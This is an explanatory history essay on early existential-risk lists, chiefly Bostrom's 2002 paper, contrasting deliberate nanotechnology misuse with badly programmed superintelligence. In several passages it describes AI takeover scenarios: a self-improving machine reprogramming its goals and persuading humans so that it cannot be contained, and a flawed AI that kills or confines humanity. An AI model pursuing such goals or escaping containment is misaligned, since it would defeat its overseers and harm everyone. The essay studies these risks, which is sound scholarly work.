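# How early lists of existential risks separated nanotechnology misuse from flawed superintelligence

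## Nanotechnology, superintelligence and existential risk around 2000

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which also ranked the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end. He placed the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off third. Fourth was a "badly programmed superintelligence", a machine far cleverer than any human but given the wrong goals by its makers. Bostrom called the order rough and meant it more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim.

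Neither technology existed when he wrote. The nanotechnology entry is mainly about a person or state with hostile intentions, while the superintelligence entry is about a mistake. People who study the risks of AI today commonly make a similar distinction between harm that people do with AI systems and harm that follows when the systems pursue goals nobody meant them to have.

### Molecular nanotechnology

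Bostrom used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology that would build objects atom by atom with programmable machines. The engineer K. Eric Drexler outlined it in a technical paper in 1981 and popularized it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The word now has a much broader meaning, which includes a good deal of ordinary chemistry and materials science at very small scales.

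The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in the same year to promote the technology and prepare for its dangers, has described the route he had in mind. Living cells already contain molecular machines that build things, so such machines are possible. Engineers would begin by redesigning proteins to hold reactive molecules in exact positions. They would use these proteins as tools to make better machines, and after several generations they would build the "assembler", a microscopic device controlled by a program. It would repeatedly hold a small group of atoms against a workpiece at a chosen point and angle so that the group bonds there.

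Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) gave figures for this, including a positioning accuracy of about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom. He has also tried to tone down popular accounts of his proposal. He told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that investigated the subject, that the proposal includes no "universal assembler" able to make any possible object, and he has called "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation.

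A replicator is a machine that can build copies of itself from materials around it. Drexler used the word for an assembler with that ability. Replication would make the technology both cheap and dangerous, because the number of machines doubles with each round of copying. If a copy took fifteen minutes, one machine would become about a trillion after ten hours, or forty doublings (2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²), provided that material and energy did not run out.

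Gray goo refers to self-replicating machines that accidentally escape control and consume the biosphere. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas proposed calling this "global ecophagy" in a 2000 paper on the Foresight Institute's website. He quoted Drexler's original warning that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Bostrom's top entry involves the same kind of machine, but released deliberately.

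Drexler later gave up the idea of microscopic swarms in favour of a desktop factory, about the size of a microwave oven, that would turn pure industrial chemicals into finished products. By the time of *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), he was arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. He still held that runaway replicators were physically possible, though nobody could build one with the tools of the day.

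Nobody can build a machine that copies itself out of dirt today either. The nearest work is on a far smaller scale. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms, to place carbon structures at chosen spots on a silicon surface (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They regard this as a foundation for programmable fabrication, but write that complete control over placement and bonding "remains a central challenge". Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) described the same line of work as progress on one basic requirement of a dream still far from reality.

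### Superintelligence, and why people expected it to gain power quickly

Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. The expectation that it would arrive suddenly rests on a feedback argument, whose best-known version the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task will also be better at designing machines, and its successors will be better still.

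Bostrom's paper also describes the loop, but starts it with an "upload", a human mind copied from a brain to a computer. Someone enhances the upload until it can work out how to make itself smarter, the smarter version is better at the next improvement, and so on. The speed of the process matters more than its end point. Other people and machines can keep pace if it is slow, but if it is sudden, one mind reaches a superhuman level while everybody else stays roughly where they were. That mind can then invent technologies that nobody else has, and Bostrom's example was nanotechnology.

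Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) is the programme for a weekend on the theme "Confronting Singularity", a hoped-for or feared point at which machine intelligence makes progress too fast to foresee. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who was to lead a session on "Run-Away AI", asked participants to assume that human-level AI was possible and would come within 5 to 30 years. He wrote that such a system could redesign itself and reprogram its own main goals, and that it was hard to see how people could contain or outsmart it. He added that it might act directly or by persuading humans, and asked whether anyone could predict or guide its goals.

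The notes for another session, on robotics, listed Bostrom as one of its two leaders and left open how fast machine intelligence would advance. They split the problem into hardware and software. Their estimates of the hardware needed to match a human brain ranged from 10¹⁴ operations per second, a figure from the roboticist Hans Moravec, to 10¹⁷ or more. Nanotechnology would exceed either figure. It might also help with the software, by letting researchers scan living brains closely enough to copy their methods. The notes left participants to debate whether a machine that had reached human level would then improve rapidly or run into diminishing returns.

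These writers expected nanotechnology to supply the computers for superintelligence, and they expected superintelligence to design nanotechnology in turn. Yet they described their worries about the two technologies in very different terms.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore includes disasters that humanity survives, if they permanently and drastically limit what it can become.

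He based the definition on a grid with two dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk, and intensity is how badly the risk would affect each member.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover from either. "Terminal" covers both death and permanent crippling, so a lifetime in prison counts as terminal for a single person. The wider term "global catastrophic risk", later the title of a volume, covers serious harm on a global scale whether or not humanity could recover. Existential risks are the worst subset of these risks.

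Bostrom added probability to the grid as a third dimension, by which he meant the best estimate available at the time. His example was the first atomic bomb test, which some of the people involved worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure of that then. Under this definition, machines that do not exist, and perhaps never will, can be on the same list as nuclear arsenals. A reader who thinks replicators are impossible has to argue that their probability is negligible, not just that nobody has built one.

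The grid does not sort risks by cause. A terrorist's replicators and a programmer's error fall in the same cell if the result is the same. Bostrom divided that cell into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, but these are also types of outcome.

### Who was writing such lists, and for whom

Few people were writing about existential risks around 2000. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly. The main predecessor he named was the philosopher John Leslie, whose book *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996) discusses several of the same dangers in its first two chapters and the ethics of extinction in its fourth. Leslie wrote for philosophers and general readers, and was also known for the doomsday argument, a probabilistic argument meant to show that people underestimate how soon humanity will die out. Bostrom thought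 that argument failed when applied to our actual case, but he called the book excellent, and Leslie commented on his paper before it appeared.

The subject reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy wrote about self-replicating technologies, including nanotechnology, and he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. In *Nanotechnology and unintended consequences*, Tenner (2001) thought it was new for the leaders of change themselves to raise the alarm. Joy also combined the fears about nanotechnology and superintelligence. Tenner mentions his speculation that robots built with nanotechnology might in effect enslave humanity.

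Joy's article came at an awkward time for the Foresight Institute. Drexler and a dozen or so colleagues had met in Monterey in February 1999 to draft safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, and they were still debating whether the text was ready for a wide readership when the article appeared. They revised the text again and planned to post it online for open review.

Bostrom first tried out his list on this community at the Foresight Institute's gathering in Palo Alto, California, held from 20 to 22 April 2001. He belonged to the same circles, having co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*). Transhumanists hope to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lifespans. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford centre that Bostrom later directed, lists his talk at the gathering as *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches: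 How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong*.

The audience were "Senior Associates", members who had promised the Foresight Institute five years of support. The institute's *Senior Associates at Work and/or Play* (2002) advertised the next year's meeting as 200 people with technical skill, money and "sheer pigheaded determination to make a difference". According to the Foresight Institute's timetable (2001), Drexler was scheduled to open both main days with "The Big Picture" on nanotechnology and computing. The Singularity Institute, founded the year before to work on self-improving AI, was given an hour on the Saturday evening. According to his acknowledgements, Bostrom gave his own talk in a special-interest session of this kind.

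Three weeks later Bostrom (2001) posted a "presentable version" of *Existential Risks* to a mailing list. He was due to present it again at a transhumanist conference in Berlin, and he published the peer-reviewed paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002. Its first readers therefore already took both nanotechnology and superintelligence seriously, and many had spent years on nanotechnology.

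They had also begun to sort the dangers. At the 2000 gathering, the nanotechnology sessions dealt with "Preventing Accidents and Abuse" and with keeping weapons from terrorists, while the session on runaway AI dealt with the machine's own goals. The split was not perfect, since Joy was tentatively scheduled for a session on whether we should trust the people who build our systems, and its opening question was about programmers working on human-level AI. A conference programme with half its speakers marked "tentative" is weak evidence of what a community believed, but it does suggest that Bostrom did not invent the contrast in his list.

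### Accident, misuse and misalignment

In today's usage, an accident is harm that the people who built or used a technology did not intend. Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with a technology. Misalignment is a narrower term for an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. Such a system need not be malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, since it may be pursuing the wrong goal very effectively.

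Under these definitions, harm from misalignment is usually a kind of accident, and some writers have classified it that way. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a review by a charity evaluator, recommended Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) for its attention to "a particular kind of accident risk". Others use "accident" only for failures in which the machine has no aims of its own.

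Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks needs some interpretation before it fits the modern categories of misalignment and misuse. He did not use the word "misalignment" but wrote of "badly programmed" and "flawed" superintelligence, attributing the fault to the programmer. He also used "misuse" somewhat differently: his entry for gray goo is titled "Accidental misuse of nanotechnology", a contradiction in terms under the modern definition, which treats misuse as deliberate.

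With that allowance, these writers around 2000 feared mainly that people would misuse nanotechnology, and that superintelligence would cause harm because its makers had made mistakes. This contrast may have shaped how people divide AI risk now, but the similarity alone doesn't show that it did, because the distinction between accidents and attacks is obvious enough that people could easily have drawn it independently. People around the Foresight Institute drew it within nanotechnology, as in the title of the institute's chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*. Showing influence would require evidence that the early texts do divide the two technologies by intent, and that later writers took the division from them.

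## How Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks: by outcome first

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks first by what would happen to humanity, then by scenario, and finally by a rough guess at each scenario's probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and badly programmed superintelligence in the same class, "bangs", which are sudden disasters that end intelligent life on Earth. But *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the volume he co-edited in 2008, puts the two technologies in different parts according to whether the harm is intended.

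### Four classes of outcome

The names come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper", and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. Bostrom defined the classes roughly as follows:

- Bang: Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act of destruction.
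- Crunch: human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.
- Shriek: some form of posthumanity arises, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- Whimper: a posthuman civilization arises, then changes gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a tiny degree.

Bostrom used "posthumanity" to mean a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater physical and intellectual capacities than ours. Three of his four classes depend on that idea. Beard and Torres (2024), in a history of research on existential risk, trace the field's first phase to an explicitly transhumanist worldview, and Bostrom's definitions fit that description. If humanity lived comfortably for a million years at about today's level of technology because the next steps proved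 too hard, Bostrom would call this a crunch, under the entry "technological arrest". Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, restated an existential risk as annihilation or a permanent and severe fall in our quality of life, which would not cover this case.

Bostrom's definitions imply a procedure for sorting risks, though he did not set one out. If intelligent life ends suddenly, the disaster is a bang. If people survive but never become posthuman, the outcome is a crunch. If they do become posthuman, the outcome is a shriek when it is narrow from the start and a whimper when it decays later.

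The same physical event can therefore fall into different classes depending on when it happens. Bostrom mentioned the speculation that a particle experiment might destabilize the vacuum of space, causing destruction that would spread at the speed of light. He called this a bang if physicists on Earth caused it. He called it a whimper if aliens caused it after humanity had spread between galaxies, because so large a civilization would take a long time to destroy. An all-out nuclear war is a bang if it kills everybody and a crunch if the survivors never regain present technology.

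Identifying a shriek also requires a value judgement, since nobody can say which futures are too narrow without knowing what is desirable. Bostrom gave an awkward example, which he left unresolved. If a good future has to include most people alive now, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world in eighty years would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead by then, barring a breakthrough in life extension or widespread freezing of bodies for later revival.

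The four classes do not quite cover everything. If the human species dwindled to nothing over several thousand years without ever becoming posthuman, its extinction would be too slow for a bang, which must be sudden, and it would not be a crunch, which requires that human life continue. Bostrom considered a gradual loss of fertility as a possible bang but left it out because he thought it too unlikely, not because it was too slow, so he seems to have applied the word "sudden" loosely.

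### The ranked list of bangs

Bostrom listed eleven bangs, five crunches, four shrieks and three whimpers. Each class includes an entry for "something unforeseen". These are the bangs in his order, each with the cause as he described it.

| Rank | Bang | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Malicious release of replicators, or an arms race between states |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | War, begun on purpose or by accident |
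| 3 | We live in a simulation and it gets shut down | A decision by whoever runs it |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | A mistake by its makers |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | An attack or a laboratory error |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo") | An accident |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Unknown |
| 8 | Physics disasters | An experiment with an unexpected result |
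| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | Nature, helped by travel, the food trade and city life |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | Nature |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Greenhouse gases and a self-reinforcing feedback |

This tentative order reflects how likely Bostrom thought each risk was to cause extinction, so a hazard can be common and deadly and still rank low. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter critical of him in the book *Calamity Theory*, calls it curious, after the coronavirus, that pandemics and extreme warming rank so low. The chapter acknowledges that he would not have counted such a pandemic as existential. He put runaway warming last partly because he hoped people would have the technology to stop it before it became truly dangerous.

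Bostrom gave a frequency only for the asteroid entry. He wrote that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which works out at 1 in 5,000 per century, and that extinction would probably take a body of 3 to 10 kilometres. The chance of extinction from an impact is therefore lower still. If we take his order literally, he thought runaway warming was even less likely than an impact to cause extinction, and everything from natural disease upwards was more likely. He gave no probabilities for the separate entries, so we can't tell how much more likely.

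Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. This figure has no date attached and covers all four classes together, so separate probabilities for nanotechnology and superintelligence can't be derived from it. He called it a subjective opinion, and based it on the specific scenarios and on more general arguments, such as those about why we see no alien civilizations. He also thought the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the true figure were only about 1 per cent.

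The list is also a poor guide to which technology he thought more dangerous overall. To estimate humanity's chances directly, Bostrom suggested giving each way of failing a probability and subtracting the total from one:

P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

This sum works only if the failures do not overlap, so a technology that could ruin the future in several ways needs several entries. A superintelligence that causes extinction is fourth among the bangs, and another faulty superintelligence is second among the shrieks. Nanotechnology is first and sixth among the bangs. Bostrom never added up the entries for either technology, so "nanotechnology first, AI fourth" compares two scenarios rather than the total risk from each technology.

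A later survey does give numbers for comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were some of the median estimates for human extinction:

| Cause | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 2% |
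| All nuclear wars | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| Extinction from any cause | 19% |

The participants thought extinction through AI as likely as extinction through nanotechnology weapons, and were less worried about nuclear war than Bostrom's 2002 ranking would suggest. They also thought extinction through nanotechnology weapons ten times as likely as extinction through a nanotechnology accident. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt", because they had left out people who gave no answer, some of whom may have meant zero, and because people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are not a random sample. Participants made separate guesses for nanotechnology weapons and accidents but a single guess for AI, covering both accidental and deliberate deaths. The 2002 list of bangs similarly divides nanotechnology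 risks more finely than AI risks.

### Where intent enters

The definition of a bang covers both accidents and deliberate acts of destruction, and the other three definitions do not mention intent. Knowing that a disaster was deliberate is therefore not enough to classify it. "Accident" must be meant very broadly here, since the bangs include comet impacts, which people do not cause.

Bostrom divided each class into entries, and he separated entries by intent only for nanotechnology. He gave deliberate and accidental misuse their own entries, with four others in between, because he expected responsible engineering to make accidents less of a worry than deliberate misuse. But he warned that the distinction between accidental and deliberate can blur in practice.

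Bostrom treated engineered diseases differently, although he could have divided them just as easily. A single entry covers the "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" who creates a doomsday virus and the researcher who creates one by mistake. His example of a mistake came from an Australian team trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They produced a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Nuclear war also has one entry, even though he noted elsewhere that Russia and the United States might use their arsenals either accidentally or deliberately.

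The list of bangs includes superintelligence only as a mistake, with no entry for someone who builds one to destroy the world. Bostrom did consider people who use a superintelligence to rule the world, but he put them among the shrieks, under totalitarian government.

In the 2002 paper, the contrast between the two technologies appears in the wording of particular entries. Some later summaries preserve it better than others. *Existential risk*, a wiki page on the online forum LessWrong, describes bangs as sudden extinction "by any cause" and gives deliberate nanotechnology misuse, accidental nanotechnology misuse and unfriendly AI as examples. *Endgame Philosophy* lists the bangs in descending order but leaves out the accidental nanotechnology entry. Anyone who knows the paper only through that chapter will think that, with nanotechnology, Bostrom worried only about its deliberate misuse.

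Bostrom did make one division by cause in his discussion of probabilities, between human-caused risks and all others. He observed that the top risks in all four classes come from our own activities. The exceptions he considered significant were the end of a simulation, an asteroid or comet, hostile aliens, and some unforeseen risks. He did not divide the human-caused risks further into accidents and attacks.

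### Superintelligence in more than one class

Bostrom's 2002 paper classifies a superintelligence with faulty goals as a bang if it annihilates humankind, and as a shriek if it takes over and carries out those goals in a posthuman world that is much worse than it could have been.

In a footnote to the catch-all entry for crunches, Bostrom considered a badly programmed superintelligence that decided to hold humanity back indefinitely. He thought it questionable whether this "could count as a whimper". The machine would have to be so limited that it did not itself count as some form of posthumanity; otherwise the case would be a shriek.

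"Whimper" looks like a slip for "crunch". In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then decays, but in this case none arises. Crunches and shrieks also differ in whether posthumanity exists, and the footnote is in the section on crunches. The journal's version of the paper has the same word as the copy on Bostrom's website, so the apparent slip was there from the start.

The footnote also makes bangs harder to identify. If a superintelligence can count as a form of posthumanity, then a machine that kills everyone and survives is arguably Earth-originating intelligent life, which has therefore not gone extinct. Read literally, the definitions might make this disaster a shriek. Bostrom classed it as a bang, presumably because he was thinking of the people killed. According to a later FAQ from his Future of Humanity Institute, quoted on LessWrong, "humanity" does not mean the biological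 species, and its replacement by intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be one if the machines' quality of life were far inferior to ours. This helps to decide whether a takeover is a disaster, but the border between bang and shriek remains unclear.

### Five scenarios, worked through

The table below shows the result of applying the definitions to five disasters involving the two technologies. The last column, which Bostrom did not use for sorting, gives the intention of the people responsible.

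| Scenario | Outcome | Class and entry | Human intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release replicators that destroy the biosphere | Sudden extinction | Bang: deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (1st of 11) | Deliberate |
| Replicators escape by accident and destroy the biosphere | Sudden extinction | Bang: accidental misuse of nanotechnology (6th of 11) | Accident |
| An AI with mistaken goals kills everyone | Sudden extinction of humankind | Bang: badly programmed superintelligence (4th of 11) | Mistake |
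| An AI with mistaken goals confines humanity for good | People survive, but most of their potential is lost | Shriek: flawed superintelligence (2nd of 4); a crunch if the AI is too limited to count as posthuman | Mistake |
| The owners of the first superintelligence rule the world through it | A posthuman world built on their narrow values | Shriek: repressive totalitarian global regime (3rd of 4) | Deliberate |

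Bostrom's 2002 paper puts terrorists who misuse nanotechnology in the same class as engineers who carelessly let replicators escape, because the result is the same. It also groups owners who impose their values on purpose through a superintelligence with programmers who impose the wrong values by mistake. A single programming error can lead to either a bang or a shriek, depending on what the machine does with its power. If Bostrom had sorted by intent, he would have put the terrorists with the owners, and the escaped replicators with the two faulty AIs.

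Small changes to a scenario can move it to another category. If the owners used their AI to halt progress before anyone became posthuman, the result would be a crunch of the kind Bostrom listed as a "misguided world government". If they imposed values that led to a rich and varied posthuman world, the outcome might not be an existential disaster, however they had come to power. Bostrom explicitly made the owners' case depend on their values.

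### What the outcome classes are good for

Bostrom wanted to know which disasters would be permanent, so it made sense to sort them by outcome. He proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. To apply this rule, people need to know which outcomes are unacceptable. The rule is the same whether a terrorist or a programmer causes the disaster.

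The classes also cover disasters that nobody causes. Bostrom noted that technological arrest "couldn't properly be said to be caused by our activities", so a list of accidents and attacks would probably have missed it. The classes can even include causes that nobody has thought of yet. Bostrom ranked "something unforeseen" seventh among the bangs, ahead of physics disasters, natural disease, asteroids and global warming.

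Sometimes the cause of a risk makes little difference to the response. Bostrom argued that the same measures, such as monitoring disease, stocking antidotes and rehearsing emergency quarantines, would reduce the risk from both natural and engineered pandemics.

Researchers still sort by outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as several possible endpoints and describes biological survival, civilizational capacity and meaningful human agency separately. It also cautions that two societies may have lost the same amount, yet only one can recover because they differ in what they have left to rebuild from. The same caution applies to Bostrom's classes. A ruined civilization is a crunch only if it never recovers, and the people living in it might have no way of knowing whether it will.

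### What they leave out

Knowing a risk's outcome class is little help in deciding how to prevent it. Terrorists using replicators and a superintelligence given the wrong goals are both "bangs", but preventing the first means controlling who has access to the technology, while preventing the second means learning how to specify the right goals. When Bostrom turned to policy, he mostly put his four classes aside and considered each hazard separately. He wanted to stop the spread of assemblers until there were reliable defences, have a watchdog arrange advance reviews of risky physics experiments, and give more money to the people who map near-Earth objects.

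Later researchers have tried to combine the two kinds of information. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk by several attributes and then maps the causal steps that lead to harm. Each analysis suggests its own protective measures. This takes far more work than putting a risk into one of four classes, but it identifies points where people could intervene.

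The list of bangs may also direct attention to the wrong kind of disaster. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas argue that it is unhelpful to concentrate on explosive catastrophes that could kill everyone at once. Slower or indirect paths, and disasters that make each other worse, can lead to the same end and may be more likely. Bostrom did acknowledge that survivors of some other cataclysm might be unable to rebuild if the easily reached coal, oil and minerals were gone. But he thought crunches were much less probable than bangs and advised readers not to let them dominate their thinking, and his ranking does not account for combinations of disasters.

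*Endgame Philosophy* objects to Bostrom's threshold because it excludes genocide. It argues that people who commit genocide are trying to remake the human condition permanently, which comes close to his own idea of curtailing humanity's potential. The objection is fair, but it would apply equally to a list that used the same threshold and sorted risks by cause.

Bostrom's sorting by outcome leaves out the people, or machines, that do the harm, which is the omission most relevant to the contrast between nanotechnology and superintelligence. Torres (2016), in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, complained that Bostrom's paper makes "only the vaguest references" to different kinds of malicious agents. That is about right, since Bostrom mentioned suicidal regimes, hate groups and lone psychopaths but did not ask how many of them would want to end the world.

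Torres argued that someone who deliberately causes human extinction has to want everyone else dead and also accept dying. Most states and political terrorists don't meet both conditions, since they want to survive or at least want their group to. Torres concluded that far more people might cause an existential disaster by mistake than on purpose. This is in tension with Bostrom's list, which ranks deliberate nanotechnology misuse first and accidental misuse sixth. It does not refute the ranking, because one determined person may be more dangerous than a thousand careful engineers, and rival states could start a nanotechnology war without anyone wanting extinction.

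Torres also listed superintelligence as an agent, and observed that other writers usually treat it as a technology. If it is an agent, a disaster like the one in Bostrom's fourth entry involves two sets of intentions. The programmers made a mistake, but the machine intentionally turns the solar system into a calculator. Bostrom could classify the case as a bang without deciding whose intentions matter, which anyone sorting risks by intent would have to do.

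## Why the 2002 list ranked deliberate nanotechnology misuse above accident

Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the bangs and its accidental misuse sixth. His main reason was that responsible engineers could make a gray goo accident extremely unlikely, but nobody can count on someone who wants to destroy the world to engineer responsibly. His second reason, which concerns states more than terrorists, was that two rivals with the technology might start an arms race that ends in war.

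Bostrom took most of the argument for this ranking from people around the Foresight Institute, who had been comparing accidents with abuse since the 1980s. They broadly agreed that abuse was the greater danger, but disagreed about what form it would take and how hard it would be to defend against.

### How fast replicators could multiply

A machine the size of a bacterium could threaten the biosphere only by copying itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's estimate, from *Engines of Creation*, of how long a copy would take. He counted fewer than 150 million atoms in the necessary parts, then allowed a billion for a wide margin. A fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules per second, and he assumed that the replicator would place atoms about as fast. At that rate, a copy would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

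If every copy immediately starts copying itself, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which is enough for 36 doublings:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

A replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds becomes about 69 billion in ten hours. If its copies could not reproduce, it would have made only 36. Drexler added that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day. Cutting the copying time to 900 seconds gives sixteen times as many machines in the same ten hours.

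Drexler's replicator floated in a bottle of chemicals, so it would stop when the chemicals ran out. Gray goo would have to feed on living things. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated how long it would need to consume all of them. He assumed a simpler machine of about 70 million atoms that copied itself in 100 seconds. He put the total mass of life on Earth at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, of which 23 per cent is carbon, so machines built mainly from carbon could reach a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. For the fastest possible growth he used the formula

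M(t) = M₀e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first replicator (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg) and τ is the copying time. Solving for t gives 100 × ln(7 × 10³²), or about 7,600 seconds, which is just over two hours. The formula assumes that each new part starts work before the rest of its machine is complete. If only complete machines can work, the same growth takes about 109 doublings, or three hours.

Freitas expected the actual process to be slower than calculated, because the calculation leaves out distance and heat. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need more than three weeks to spread around the world from a single place, but only about 40 minutes from a million release sites about 20 kilometres apart. An accident would probably start in one laboratory, while an attacker could distribute the machines first, which Freitas compared to an aircraft scattering leaflets in wartime.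 A deliberate release could therefore spread much faster than an accidental one, even with identical machines.

### Why accidents seemed preventable

Drexler's original warning was about accidents. He wrote in 1986 that "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." Bostrom nevertheless cited the same book to support his claim that accidents are the smaller concern. Drexler's other comments help explain the citation. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) recalled that he had also explained in 1986 why sensibly designed replicators would need specially prepared materials and be "useful but harmless". In a later afterword to the book, he described the problem as one of abuse, not accidents. Bostrom's other two citations for the claim were Freitas's paper and a Foresight Institute briefing from 1987–1991 called "Accidents, Malice, Progress, and Other Topics".

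Bostrom listed four precautions against accidents, for which he cited the institute's guidelines of 2000. None of them would restrain an attacker.

| Precaution | How it prevents a runaway | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid self-replication | The machines cannot multiply | Design machines that can |
| Require a rare feedstock chemical | Escaped machines starve | Make them feed on ordinary organic matter |
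| Seal the environment | The machines cannot reach the biosphere | Release them |
| Make mutations fatal | A faulty copy stops working and cannot evolve | Keep this feature, since the original design is already lethal |

The fullest early version of the argument is in *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future* (1991) by Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, which the Foresight Institute has put online. They expected nanotechnology to reduce ordinary accidents such as oil spills and medical mistakes, and treated runaway replicators separately, as "extraordinary accidents". In their example, taken from an episode of *Star Trek*, somebody goes to great trouble to build a bacterium-sized machine that eats almost anything and survives outdoors. The builder adds a few safeguards, perhaps a clock that switches the machine off, but the clock fails. The chapter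 compares this to wiring a house with dynamite and relying on a safety catch, where the real mistake is installing the dynamite.

They also doubted that anyone would have a good reason to build such a machine. A car that foraged for fuel in the forest would be harder to design than one that runs on petrol, and it would cost more and break down more often. They quoted Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher then at Xerox, who made the same point by comparing such machines with bacteria. Bacteria must make all twenty amino acids and many other compounds themselves because they live in a hostile world. A machine in a factory gets its parts delivered, so this ability would only waste time and energy.

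Under a proposed design rule, no replicator could run on a fuel that is common in nature. A replicator that obeyed the rule could no more live in the wild than a car could refuel itself from tree sap. The rule's proponents wrote that "crashes and explosions occur in machinery by accident, but complex new capabilities don't."

The car comparison is a good reply to the claim that any self-copying machine would destroy the world if it escaped. It is weaker for machines meant to work outdoors, such as those that clean up pollution. The authors answered that a factory could make these in any number, so they would not need to copy themselves.

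Freitas agreed that building a replicator able to digest living matter would take a long, deliberate effort, and that one was highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. But he allowed that one could also come from experiments meant to create general-purpose artificial life, perhaps with genetic algorithms, which vary designs at random and keep the most successful. Researchers running such experiments might mean no harm, but they would be deliberately pursuing the abilities that the design rule forbids. Freitas wanted an immediate international moratorium on these experiments in non-biological hardware, though not in software.

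In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, took the first precaution in the table further. They argued that factories do not need replicators and proposed a hierarchy of machine tools instead. The Foresight Institute publicized the paper in a press release, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) wrote that a machine pulled out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket.

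If industry has no use for replicators, there will be few or none to escape by accident. But someone could still design one as a weapon. The work of Phoenix, who later co-wrote the nanotechnology chapter in the 2008 volume, therefore strengthens Bostrom's reason for ranking misuse above accident.

### Why attacks seemed harder to stop

Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than an effective defence against it. The defence he had in mind was Drexler's "active shield", a kind of worldwide immune system made of nanomachines. If the weapon comes first, everyone's safety will depend on keeping the technology out of the wrong hands until the defence is ready. This could be difficult, because making replicators would not require the rare radioactive isotopes or large, easily identified plants that nuclear weapons do.

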